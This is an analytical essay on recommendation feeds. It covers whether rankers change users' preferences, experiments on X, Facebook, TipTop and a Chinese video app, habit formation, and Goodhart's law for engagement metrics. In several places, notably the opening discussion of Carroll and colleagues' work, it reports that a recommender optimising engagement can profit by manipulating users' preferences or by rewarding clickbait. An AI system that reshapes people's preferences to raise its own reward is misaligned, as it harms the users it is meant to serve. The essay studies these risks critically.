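If a feed does change someone's preferences, whether it did her any good may depend on which preferences, old or new, we judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. If a system adds up his reactions as they happen, the total is zero after two theories and positive from the third onwards. Bob is then glad that he was shown them, though he would have been appalled before he changed.

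Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had been a believer when he joined, under the same rule the system would keep him one, and convert him back if he ever had doubts. Following someone's initial preferences can also go against what he later wants. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one, no matter how unhappy he was.

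Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious problem with each.

| Judge recommendations by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| What the user wants at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| What she wants at the end | Ignores any objections she had earlier |
| What she wanted at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| What she would have come to want without the system | Gives up on helping her to improve on that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
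| What she wants at each moment, if the system leaves her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often permits the system to do almost nothing |
| Her immediate reaction alone | Can reward clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, all of which must prefer the result to having no system | Often permits the system to do nothing at all |

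Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks further ahead has more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from it. The researchers prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by changing a user if she would then bring a higher average reward than she ever could unchanged. But a system that looks only one step ahead will miss delayed harms, such as people losing trust in a site full of clickbait. This is partly why YouTube explored looking further ahead.

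We can't tell from the numbers alone whether a change is acceptable. Suppose that Bob disliked opera instead of conspiracy theories, and that one evening of it made him a lifelong fan. The numbers would be the same, but most people would think the change was good for him. Whether a change is acceptable seems to depend on how it came about and whether Bob could judge it for himself, which a log of his reactions doesn't show.

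For a feed, users' earlier preferences are probably most useful as a warning. If users would have objected at the start to what they now watch, and the change has also raised engagement, the company has good reason to investigate. It shouldn't simply reverse the change, because people often join a platform to discover things they don't yet want. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that systems can make acceptable trade-offs without a complete theory, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

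If rankers change their users, it is harder to tell whether an objective carries over to new ones. A newcomer's considered judgement in her first week may differ from the one she would give a year later. If a company surveys only its established users, all its responses come from people the feed has already had a chance to change.

### Users who steer the ranker

People also change their behaviour to influence what a ranker shows them. Performative prediction can describe the resulting data without explaining them. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people's behaviour responds to a model, while other approaches model what people are trying to achieve.

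In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for such steering with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions, in which the player chose songs at random. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

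People who thought likes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time mattered most rated 6.4. The songs came from the same random pool, so the difference was due to what people believed about the algorithm. Those who expected personal recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each one. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the system their tastes.

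Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That would not easily explain why participants told only about listening time gave fewer likes than those told nothing about the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, about 47% described steering their recommendations in everyday life, though this figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that similar ones would not take over their feeds.

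People might also use such tactics to protect themselves from the changes in the simulations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who clicks less whenever her opinion has moved too far from where it began. The paper shows that this limits the drift, even if her friends keep clicking and influencing her. However, the model assumes that her original opinion always keeps some influence on her, and that she notices how far she has moved, which someone whose views shifted slowly over a year might not do.

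Some users also try to influence other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, 32 of whom had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others would see. Some take part in campaigns to promote authors they believe the algorithm suppresses. The researchers simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads and found that it could greatly improve recommendations for readers with niche tastes while barely affecting overall accuracy. This matters for newcomers because their first feeds depend on other people's clicks, some of which reflect support for a cause more than personal taste.

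New users probably haven't learned to steer the ranker yet. In the music experiment, the prospect of personal recommendations led frequent users of music services to rate 4.67 more songs, but occasional users to rate only 1.54 more. This evidence is indirect, since occasional users aren't necessarily new and may care less about recommendations. But it suggests that the same action can mean different things depending on who takes it.

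Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 experienced users and 100 newcomers each watch a cat video to the end. Most experienced users who don't want more cat videos have learned to scroll past them, so 80 of the 100 who finish this one would welcome another. The newcomers watched because it was funny, and only 50 of them want more. If the ranker shows them all more cat videos, it disappoints 20 experienced users and 50 newcomers. After a week of cat videos, some of those newcomers will learn to scroll past too, and the ranker's prediction that people who finish a cat video want more will become more accurate for newcomers.

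## Whether ranked feeds leave a lasting mark on users

Experiments on real platforms can test whether feeds change people, which the simulations only assumed, and the rival views imply different results. If years of ranking have changed existing users, evidence from their logs could be misleading about newcomers, who do not yet resemble them. The evidence may transfer if ranking has only given existing users more of what they already liked, because newcomers would then probably resemble them from the start.

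### The person, the account and the stored profile

Suppose a woman has used a video app for a year and now watches cookery videos most evenings. She may have come to love cooking, or at least formed a habit of watching it. Her account follows forty cooks, many of whom she found through the ranker. The company also stores a profile that the ranker has computed from her history, which is similar to the profiles of other cookery fans. Each of these helps to keep her watching cookery videos.

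| Where the effect lies | What it consists of | What would remove it | What a newcomer has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Tastes, habits and opinions | Time or new experiences | Her own, formed elsewhere |
| The account | Follows and subscriptions | Unfollowing everyone | Nothing yet |
| The stored profile | What the ranker has inferred from her history | Deleting that history | Nothing yet |

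A user who opens a second account under another name loses the follows and profile of the first but keeps their tastes and habits. None of the experiments below separated the account from the user this cleanly. They changed what people saw or how much they used their phones, so we have to infer from the results whether any lasting effect was in the account or in the user.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

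The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that switched ranking on for some users of X and off for others. In 2023, X let people choose between the ranked "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied Americans who used X at least several times a month, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into four groups, based on which feed they used before the experiment and which they used during it.

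| Views at the end | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

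The people who never left the chronological feed differed in their views from the other groups. Those who moved to the ranked feed ended up with views much like those of people who had used it all along, while those who moved away from it hardly differed from those who stayed. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them a negligible 0.02 in the same direction, rather than reversing the effect. The comparison for switching off included about three times as many people (3,759) as the one for switching on (1,206), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of a reversal.

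Engagement showed the same pattern, but less clearly. An index of how much people used X rose by 0.14 standard deviations when ranking was switched on and fell by 0.06 when it was switched off. These margins of error overlap, as the true rise could plausibly be as small as 0.03 and the true fall as large as 0.12. The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore much better for political views than for engagement.

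Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. People who were newly exposed to the ranked feed used X more, as its builders intended, but with no measurable gain in well-being. However, life satisfaction is a blunt measure, and a feed could easily be worth having without raising it within seven weeks.

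### Accounts that people kept following

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues examined what the two feeds contained and whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11% in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts (17% compared with 15%) but only slightly more liberal ones.

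People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, they were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If both groups had then used a chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks with ranking would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts. A chronological feed shows posts without ranking them, so this difference must come from the accounts people followed. People who moved away from the ranked feed showed no such change, because they kept following the same accounts.

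A few new follows can change a feed a good deal. Suppose someone follows 50 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranker introduces her to five activists who each post ten times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, half of the 100 posts in it will come from the activists. (These numbers are invented, but prolific accounts may help to explain how a modest change in follows produced a 60% difference.)

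The experiment therefore shows a lasting change in which accounts people follow, and a change in opinions that switching ranking off did not reverse. It can't show whether the new opinions persist because people have changed their minds for good or because the activists they now follow keep repeating the argument. To find out, researchers would have to remove the new follows from some people's accounts and see whether their opinions drifted back.

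A more basic problem is that participants had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were about a year and a half older on average, were more likely to have a degree, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. Someone who turns off a default feed because she wants to pick her own sources might also react unusually to being put back on it. This weakens the comparison between switching ranking on and switching it off, but not the finding that switching it on changed people's views, because the researchers chose at random which chronological users to switch.

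None of these participants were new to X, and many had presumably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default. If that earlier exposure had already had part of its effect, people who had never seen a ranked feed might change more. But they might change less, because many newcomers use X irregularly, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects among irregular users. The political effect was concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views were largely unaffected. A ranked feed that favoured other content could change the views of different groups, or have no effect on anyone's views.

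### Why the Meta experiment found no effect on attitudes

Meta's three-month test of chronological feeds in 2020, which sharply reduced the time people spent, also measured political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, report that the chronological feed contained more political content and more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But the feed had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes during the US election campaign.

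Everyone in the experiment had already been using a ranked feed, and the researchers could only take it away, so the result does not show that ranking has no effect on political attitudes. It matches the result from the half of the X experiment in which people gave up ranking, but neither measured what happened when those people first encountered a ranked feed. The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the X experiment found no effect on party hostility either. It found effects on policy priorities and views of current events, which are probably easier to change.

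Gauthier and colleagues also draw a comparison with a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced people's political polarisation. Deactivation cuts people off from both the ranking and the accounts they follow, whereas a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place. This fits the idea that much of the lasting effect comes from the accounts people follow. The evidence is only suggestive, because people who deactivate Facebook also lose everything else on it, including their friends' posts and the advertisements.

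*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) shows the same limit in a simulation of a Twitter-like network. Its chronological feed shows users only accounts they have already retweeted, so removing the ranking can only redistribute attention among existing connections. Engagement spread more evenly across those accounts and fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the months. The model cannot show which connections users would have chosen if they had never had a ranked feed.

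Milli and colleagues found that people felt more positive about their own political side and more negative about the other immediately after reading posts from Twitter's ranked feed than after reading chronological posts. They don't know whether these reactions last. Ranking may also have effects that no experiment on individual readers can detect. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment did not measure how ranking affects what people write. Users with a chronological feed still read posts by people who have learned what the ranker promotes, and so will new users, whichever feed they choose.

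### Random posts for two million people

An experiment in India provides the best evidence for the opposing view, that people's tastes are largely fixed. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform she calls TipTop, which has about 200 million users. From February to December 2023, TipTop showed randomly drawn posts to 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the normal ranked feed. Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 of these users, who used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

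TipTop made the feed random by replacing each treated user's stored profile with random numbers. People on the platform rarely follow each other, so their accounts hold little else that could preserve an effect. The experiment therefore comes close to removing everything the system had learned about users without changing the users themselves.

Kalra focused on toxic posts, which she identified with Google's software for detecting abusive language. Many of them were directed at India's Muslim minority. The table shows the results for all users, and for the fifths of users whose feeds had contained the smallest and largest shares of toxic posts before the experiment.

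| In the first month | All users | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed with the ranked feed | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Effect of random posts on toxic posts viewed | −27% | About +30% | −49% |
| Effect on toxic posts shared | −20% | No increase | −34% |
| Effect on all posts viewed | −14% | No fall | −23% |

Time on TipTop fell by 35%, from almost seven hours a month to about four and a half. The chance that a user would share a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. This rise came from the people who had previously seen the most toxic posts, who now saw fewer but shared a larger proportion of them. In a later survey, they reported spending more time on other apps. *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026), a summary of the work for a talk, attributes the 27% fall in exposure to toxic posts mainly to the users most interested in them spending less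 time on TipTop. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from people pursuing that interest elsewhere.

Kalra then estimated how much sharing depends on exposure. In her model, the toxic proportion of what someone shares is:

toxic proportion of shares = (toxic proportion of feed)^θ × (own taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

If θ is 0, people share according to their own taste whatever they see, and if it is 1, they share in proportion to what they see. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. Suppose 10% of the posts a user would share by taste alone are toxic, and the platform cuts the toxic share of their feed from 10% to 5%. The toxic share of what they pass on falls only to 0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84, or about 9%. Kalra concludes that existing tastes largely determine behaviour and that the ranker mostly caters to them.

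If she is right, the ranker would not have shaped existing users' tastes, so new users drawn from the same population should have a similar range. This would strengthen the case for applying evidence from existing users to newcomers.

But the measure of taste comes from how people behaved in December 2022, when they already had ranked feeds. The model assumes that each person's feed at that time contained exactly as much toxic content as that person wanted. Suppose toxic posts made up 10% of what each of two women shared that month. One held such views before she joined TipTop. The other joined for the popular "good morning" greetings and acquired the taste from a year of ranked posts. The model assigns both women a taste of 10%, and if the second woman's new taste is now settled, both will respond to random posts in the same way. As in performative prediction, a feed can match a person's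 taste because the feed helped form that taste.

Some of Kalra's results count against this rival reading. People in the lowest fifth saw about 30% more toxic posts for a month and did not share more of them. If exposure quickly created a taste for toxic posts, sharing should have risen at least slightly. Kalra's team also surveyed more than 8,000 people and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups after the experiment. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of about five percentage points. This is good evidence against a large effect, but the differences in the X experiment were about five to seven points, so an effect near the bottom of that range could have gone unnoticed.

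Tastes could still form slowly. The analysis of sharing covers one month, and a taste that took a year to develop might easily survive that long without reinforcement. Kalra also left out anyone who joined after the experiment began, because the platform had chosen its groups beforehand. Those users could have shown what people do on TipTop before its ranker has learned anything about them. The experiment shows that people's behaviour did not depend much on what the system was currently showing them, but not where their tastes came from.

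### A campaign that taught the ranker something

The stored profile can keep an effect going after its cause has gone. In late April 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms began a week-long campaign urging people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most under thirty seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users, and stopped once a person had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 who had the normal feed.

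During the campaign, when the platform promoted the videos, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained 0.8–1% higher for six weeks after the campaign and then returned to normal, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and so had too little evidence of their interest to correct this. This is similar to the platform that never finds the fans of niche items. The campaign forced the ranker to show these people something different, and it seems to have learned from their response.

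To test this, the researchers measured what the system recommended separately from how often people watched those recommendations. Over the next eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, anime 2.5% and sport 1.3%, while books, cars and farming took up smaller shares. Categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video ranker does not select, did not change. We would expect this pattern if the system had revised its profiles of users, and it is harder to explain if people had come to like the whole app more.

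The evidence is still indirect, since the researchers did not examine the profiles. Celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign promoted, gained only 0.6% over those eight weeks, much less than games. People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each category, but a stronger habit of watching late at night could produce the same result. A ranker learns from what people do, so its recommendations would have shifted even if the people had changed first. We can't tell from the experiment whether the recommendations or the people changed first, or whether both changed.

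The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the whole increase came from people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their late-night use must have risen by about 93%. It seems unlikely that a single short video did this directly, so the ranker may have amplified a small initial response. The size of the effect may also be a reason to wait for a second experiment before relying on the exact figures.

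Even so, the study is reasonable evidence that a system can retain the effects of a week-long event. A campaign meant to help people sleep had kept them awake, but Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the extra viewing was good or bad for them.

### Habits that outlast a payment

A feed can also have a lasting effect on a user without changing her opinions or tastes, if she forms a habit. Economists call it habit formation when using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. They say that someone has a self-control problem if she uses more today than she would have chosen in advance. For *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

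To test for habits, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, about a third of the original reduction. In the following three weeks, the difference was 12 minutes, or about a fifth.

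People predicted this persistence quite accurately but did little to prepare for it. Those who knew they would soon be paid to cut down could have made it easier by starting early. Before the payments began, they reduced their use by only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. New users might likewise know that an app is habit-forming but give little weight to that when they start using it.

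To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, most of which they could not immediately override. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept doing so into the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Combining the results in a model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the 22-minute drop because each extra session today makes another more likely tomorrow, so habits multiply the effect of temptation.

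According to the model, a new user with the same temptations but no accumulated habit would start with an excess closer to 22 minutes a day and move towards 48 as the habit grew. Predictions of her use based on established users' logs would then be too high at first, and a growing part of her later use would be time she would not have chosen in advance. The excess also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%.

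The estimates come from volunteers who answered advertisements on Facebook and Instagram during the first months of the pandemic, and the 48-minute figure depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade. The experiment changed how much people used their apps, not how the apps ranked posts, so it can't show how much of the habit is due to ranking. It also doesn't completely separate effects on the person from effects in the other two places. Someone who stops using an app for three weeks may return to a feed that suits her less well because the ranker has less recent data about her. This could explain some of her lower use afterwards.

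### What a newcomer starts without

There is good evidence that ranked feeds have lasting effects on a user's account, suggestive evidence that they have lasting effects on the stored profile, and mixed evidence that they have lasting effects on the person. Habits seem to last at least some weeks after the conditions that produced them end. We don't yet know whether ranking changes deeper tastes, because the users in Kalra's experiment already had theirs when it began, and the changes in opinion on X may have depended on the accounts people had come to follow.

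Someone who joins a platform today has no follows and no stored profile, so evidence from existing users should be least reliable for her first weeks, even if she has the same tastes. This matters particularly when a company measures the effect of ranking by turning it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing users watch for 50 minutes a day with ranking and 45 without it. The company concludes that ranking adds 5 minutes, but those users still follow all the accounts that ranking helped them find. A newcomer who never had a ranked feed might watch for only 20 minutes, so the full contribution of ranking to her viewing would be 30. If ranking does harm, the same test would underestimate that too, as may have happened with political attitudes on Facebook.

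The gap between newcomers and existing users could also close quickly. On X, seven weeks of using the ranked feed changed whom people followed and brought their answers close to those of its long-standing users. A company that waited two months to check its predictions could therefore miss the gap.

Even new users may have been influenced by a ranker. The shared parts of the model have learned from everyone else's behaviour, and Luo and colleagues warn that even their comparison group may have received slightly different recommendations because of what the treated users watched. New users may also bring tastes and habits from another app. TipTop grew rapidly after India banned TikTok in 2020, and someone who switched from TikTok would have had no history on TipTop but perhaps a long one with a very similar ranker.

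## Whether a metric still tracks value once it is maximised

Even if ranked feeds did not change their users, engineers and critics would still disagree about whether a company should maximise engagement. Engineers can fairly point out that people tend to engage more with things they value. Critics can accept this and reply that a correlation across ordinary posts may not hold among the few highest-scoring posts, which are the only ones a feed shows.

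The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a version popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

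Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The examples from feeds are invented.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | A dull video ranks first because many people left it playing while they cooked |
| Extremal | The metric tracks the goal over its usual range but not beyond it | People who watch for an hour a day enjoy the app more than those who watch for ten minutes, but people who watch for nine hours can't stop |
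| Causal | The company raises the metric in a way that bypasses the goal | Satisfied people open the app often, so the company sends more notifications, which raise visits but not satisfaction |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the metric for their own ends | A creator puts a shocking thumbnail on an ordinary video |

Regressional failures affect every imperfect metric, even if nobody cheats and nothing changes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls them the easiest to deal with, because a company that knows the typical size of the errors can lower its expectations to match. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, since the data come from the range where the metric still worked. Manheim and Garrabrant compare them to a model's predictions about cases unlike those it learned from, and a new user may be such a case.

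### The same score for a new user

The regressional kind is enough to make an objective worth less to newcomers. Suppose that an item's score on the engagement metric has two parts:

score = value to the user + error

The error covers everything besides value that affects engagement, such as curiosity, boredom or a misleading title. Let value and error be independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, each with a variance of 1 (variance is a measure of spread). The expected value of an item is then:

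expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Value and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. An item that scores 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5.

Now suppose that the error has a variance of 3 for new users, who may click on things just to find out what they are and haven't learned which titles mislead. For them, a score of 3 means an expected value of only 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75. That is half the value for other users, even though new users' tastes have the same average and spread and the company has changed nothing, because their actions are a less accurate measure of what they value.

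Halving the expected value of every item doesn't change the order of a newcomer's feed. It matters when the company weighs an item's value against something else, such as the annoyance of being interrupted. Suppose the app sends a notification whenever an item scores 3, and each interruption reduces the value to the user by 1. Existing users gain a net 0.5 on average from each notification, while new users lose 0.25.

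New users could even appear to be doing better in the company's figures. The table shows an item that only just makes the top 1% for each group.

| | Existing users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of error | 1 | 3 |
| Score of the item | 3.29 | 4.65 |
| Expected value of the item | 1.64 | 1.16 |

New users engage more with their top-ranked items but get less value from them. A more accurate ranker would not help, because engagement would still differ from value even if the ranker predicted every click. To correct for this gap, the company would have to measure it among new users, which it can't do from engagement logs alone because they don't record value.

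### When the highest scores are mostly error

In this example, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so maximising the metric is disappointing but harmless. That depends on the error having a light tail, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, as extreme heights are. Wealth, by contrast, has a heavy tail, so one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a stadium combined.

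Suppose a ranker scores a million posts, half of them worth 1 to a user and half worth 0. Its scores are almost exactly right, except that it overestimates one post in a thousand by between 100 and 10,000, regardless of the post's value. If the ranker picks the top half of the posts by score, nearly all of them are good. If it picks only the top thousandth, it gets the overestimated posts, and half of those are worthless. Being more selective reduces the average value from almost 1 to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

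El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens in general as a company selects only higher and higher scores. They also treat the metric as the goal plus an error, and their main results assume that the goal and the error are independent. They call Goodhart's law weak if the metric and the goal become uncorrelated among the top scores, which makes further selection useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

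| Value | Error | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Expected value keeps rising, though the correlation very slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, a fairly light tail | Expected value levels off (weak) |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, a heavy tail | Expected value rises, then falls back to that of a random choice (strong) |
| Power law | Power law | The metric works very well if value has the heavier tail, and selection can do harm if the error does |

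A high overall correlation between a metric and the goal gives little protection if the metric's error is heavy-tailed. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough calculation, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed that shows 20 posts out of 2,000 candidates is selecting the top 1%, and an engagement metric is very unlikely to track the goal that closely.

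Independence is a doubtful assumption for a feed, because a misleading title helps a poor post more than a good one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and define the terms by what happens to the goal itself. Goodhart's law is weak if the goal's expected value stays below its maximum however strong the selection, and strong if it falls to its minimum. They add a benign case, in which the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum.

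If value and error both follow bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the law is benign even when the two are related, provided that value varies more than error does. The formula becomes:

expected value = score × (variance of value + covariance) / (variance of value + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

Covariance measures how much value and error rise and fall together, and it is negative if worse items tend to have larger errors. The new users in the example don't meet the condition, because their error varies more than value does. If their covariance is −1.2, an item that scores 3 has an expected value of 3 × (1 − 1.2)/(1 + 3 − 2.4) = −0.375, which is below average. For existing users, whose value and error vary equally, the formula still gives 1.5 with any covariance above −1. So one objective could help existing users and harm new ones even without a heavy tail, but only if worse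 items were strongly associated with larger errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyse a case with heavy-tailed error in which the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors. Selection then drives the expected value towards zero, its minimum. Each doubling of a high threshold cuts the expected value to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to an eighth with a slightly lighter tail. The results for independent errors would suggest the reverse, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough.

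### Heavy tails in a feed

A score like X's can't have an infinite tail, because it multiplies probabilities, which never exceed 1, by fixed weights. But selecting the top-scoring posts can still do harm over a limited range, as it did in the example of the million posts. In practice, the harm depends on whether those few posts scored highly for reasons unrelated to their value.

A metric seems more likely to stop tracking value at its highest scores if it includes counts that can snowball, such as shares of shares. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report from internal documents that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the score. This pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a post that scored a billion would still come first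 with half that. Facebook wanted to demote these posts, so at least some of its most extreme scores probably didn't reflect high value.

New users may be especially exposed to such errors because their first feeds depend more on other people's responses, and total counts of views and shares have much heavier tails than one person's chance of a click.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that heavy tails can also arise when a system influences its users. They simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose preferences drift towards what she sees. They compared the algorithms using a metric that underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on this metric gave her a satisfaction of 986, while the best available gave her 56,539. They present this as an illustration, and the large gap depends on how they built the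 simulation. The result is still a good reason not to treat a correlation as proof that a metric is safe to maximise.

### Creators make what the ranker rewards

So far, the ranker has chosen from a fixed set of posts, but real creators notice which posts do well and make more like them. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators who believed that algorithms favour controversy changed what they made.

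Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper and make the item worse for the user. In a simple version:

engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = 1 + quality − tricks / tolerance

cost to the creator = quality + (price of tricks × tricks)

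The platform excludes any item that would make the user worse off than not watching, then recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. Its creator earns 1. Suppose users have a tolerance of 1 and the price of tricks is 0.1.

| | Quality | Tricks | Cost | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effortless item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest item | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
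| Item with tricks | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 0 |

The two items take the same effort to make, but the one with tricks easily wins on engagement and gives the user no value. Its creator still has to invest in quality, because users wouldn't put up with so many tricks otherwise. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance for tricks and tricks take some effort to add, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer, so a platform can't expect to find clickbait only on bad videos.

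If the platform recommended items at random, creators in this example would have no reason to put in any effort, and users would get effortless items worth 1 each, which is more than they get under engagement ranking. This result holds only if effortless items are worth something to users, and it can reverse when users differ in tolerance. The example also counts against random feeds as a remedy, because the honest item is better for users than either outcome and random recommendations don't reward creators for making it.

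Making tricks harder can lower quality. If the effort needed per unit of trickery rises to 0.5, a creator who puts in 0.65 in total and pushes the user's benefit to zero can reach a quality of only 0.1. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that publishing the ranking formula may raise quality, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game it. That advice is hard to rely on, because users in the example get no benefit whether tricks are easier or harder.

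Newcomers may also face a problem unrelated to prediction, because creators in the model have adjusted their items to the tolerance of the existing audience. For a newcomer with half that tolerance, the item with tricks has a benefit of 1 + 0.5 − (1.5 / 0.5) = −1.5. In the model she would refuse it, because users know what an item is like before they choose it, but a real newcomer might only find out by watching.

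Immorlica and colleagues support their claim that tricks and quality go together with survey data on the Twitter feeds of 1,730 people. They treat anger as a trick and likes as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But people may like a tweet because it is angry, so this evidence is weak.

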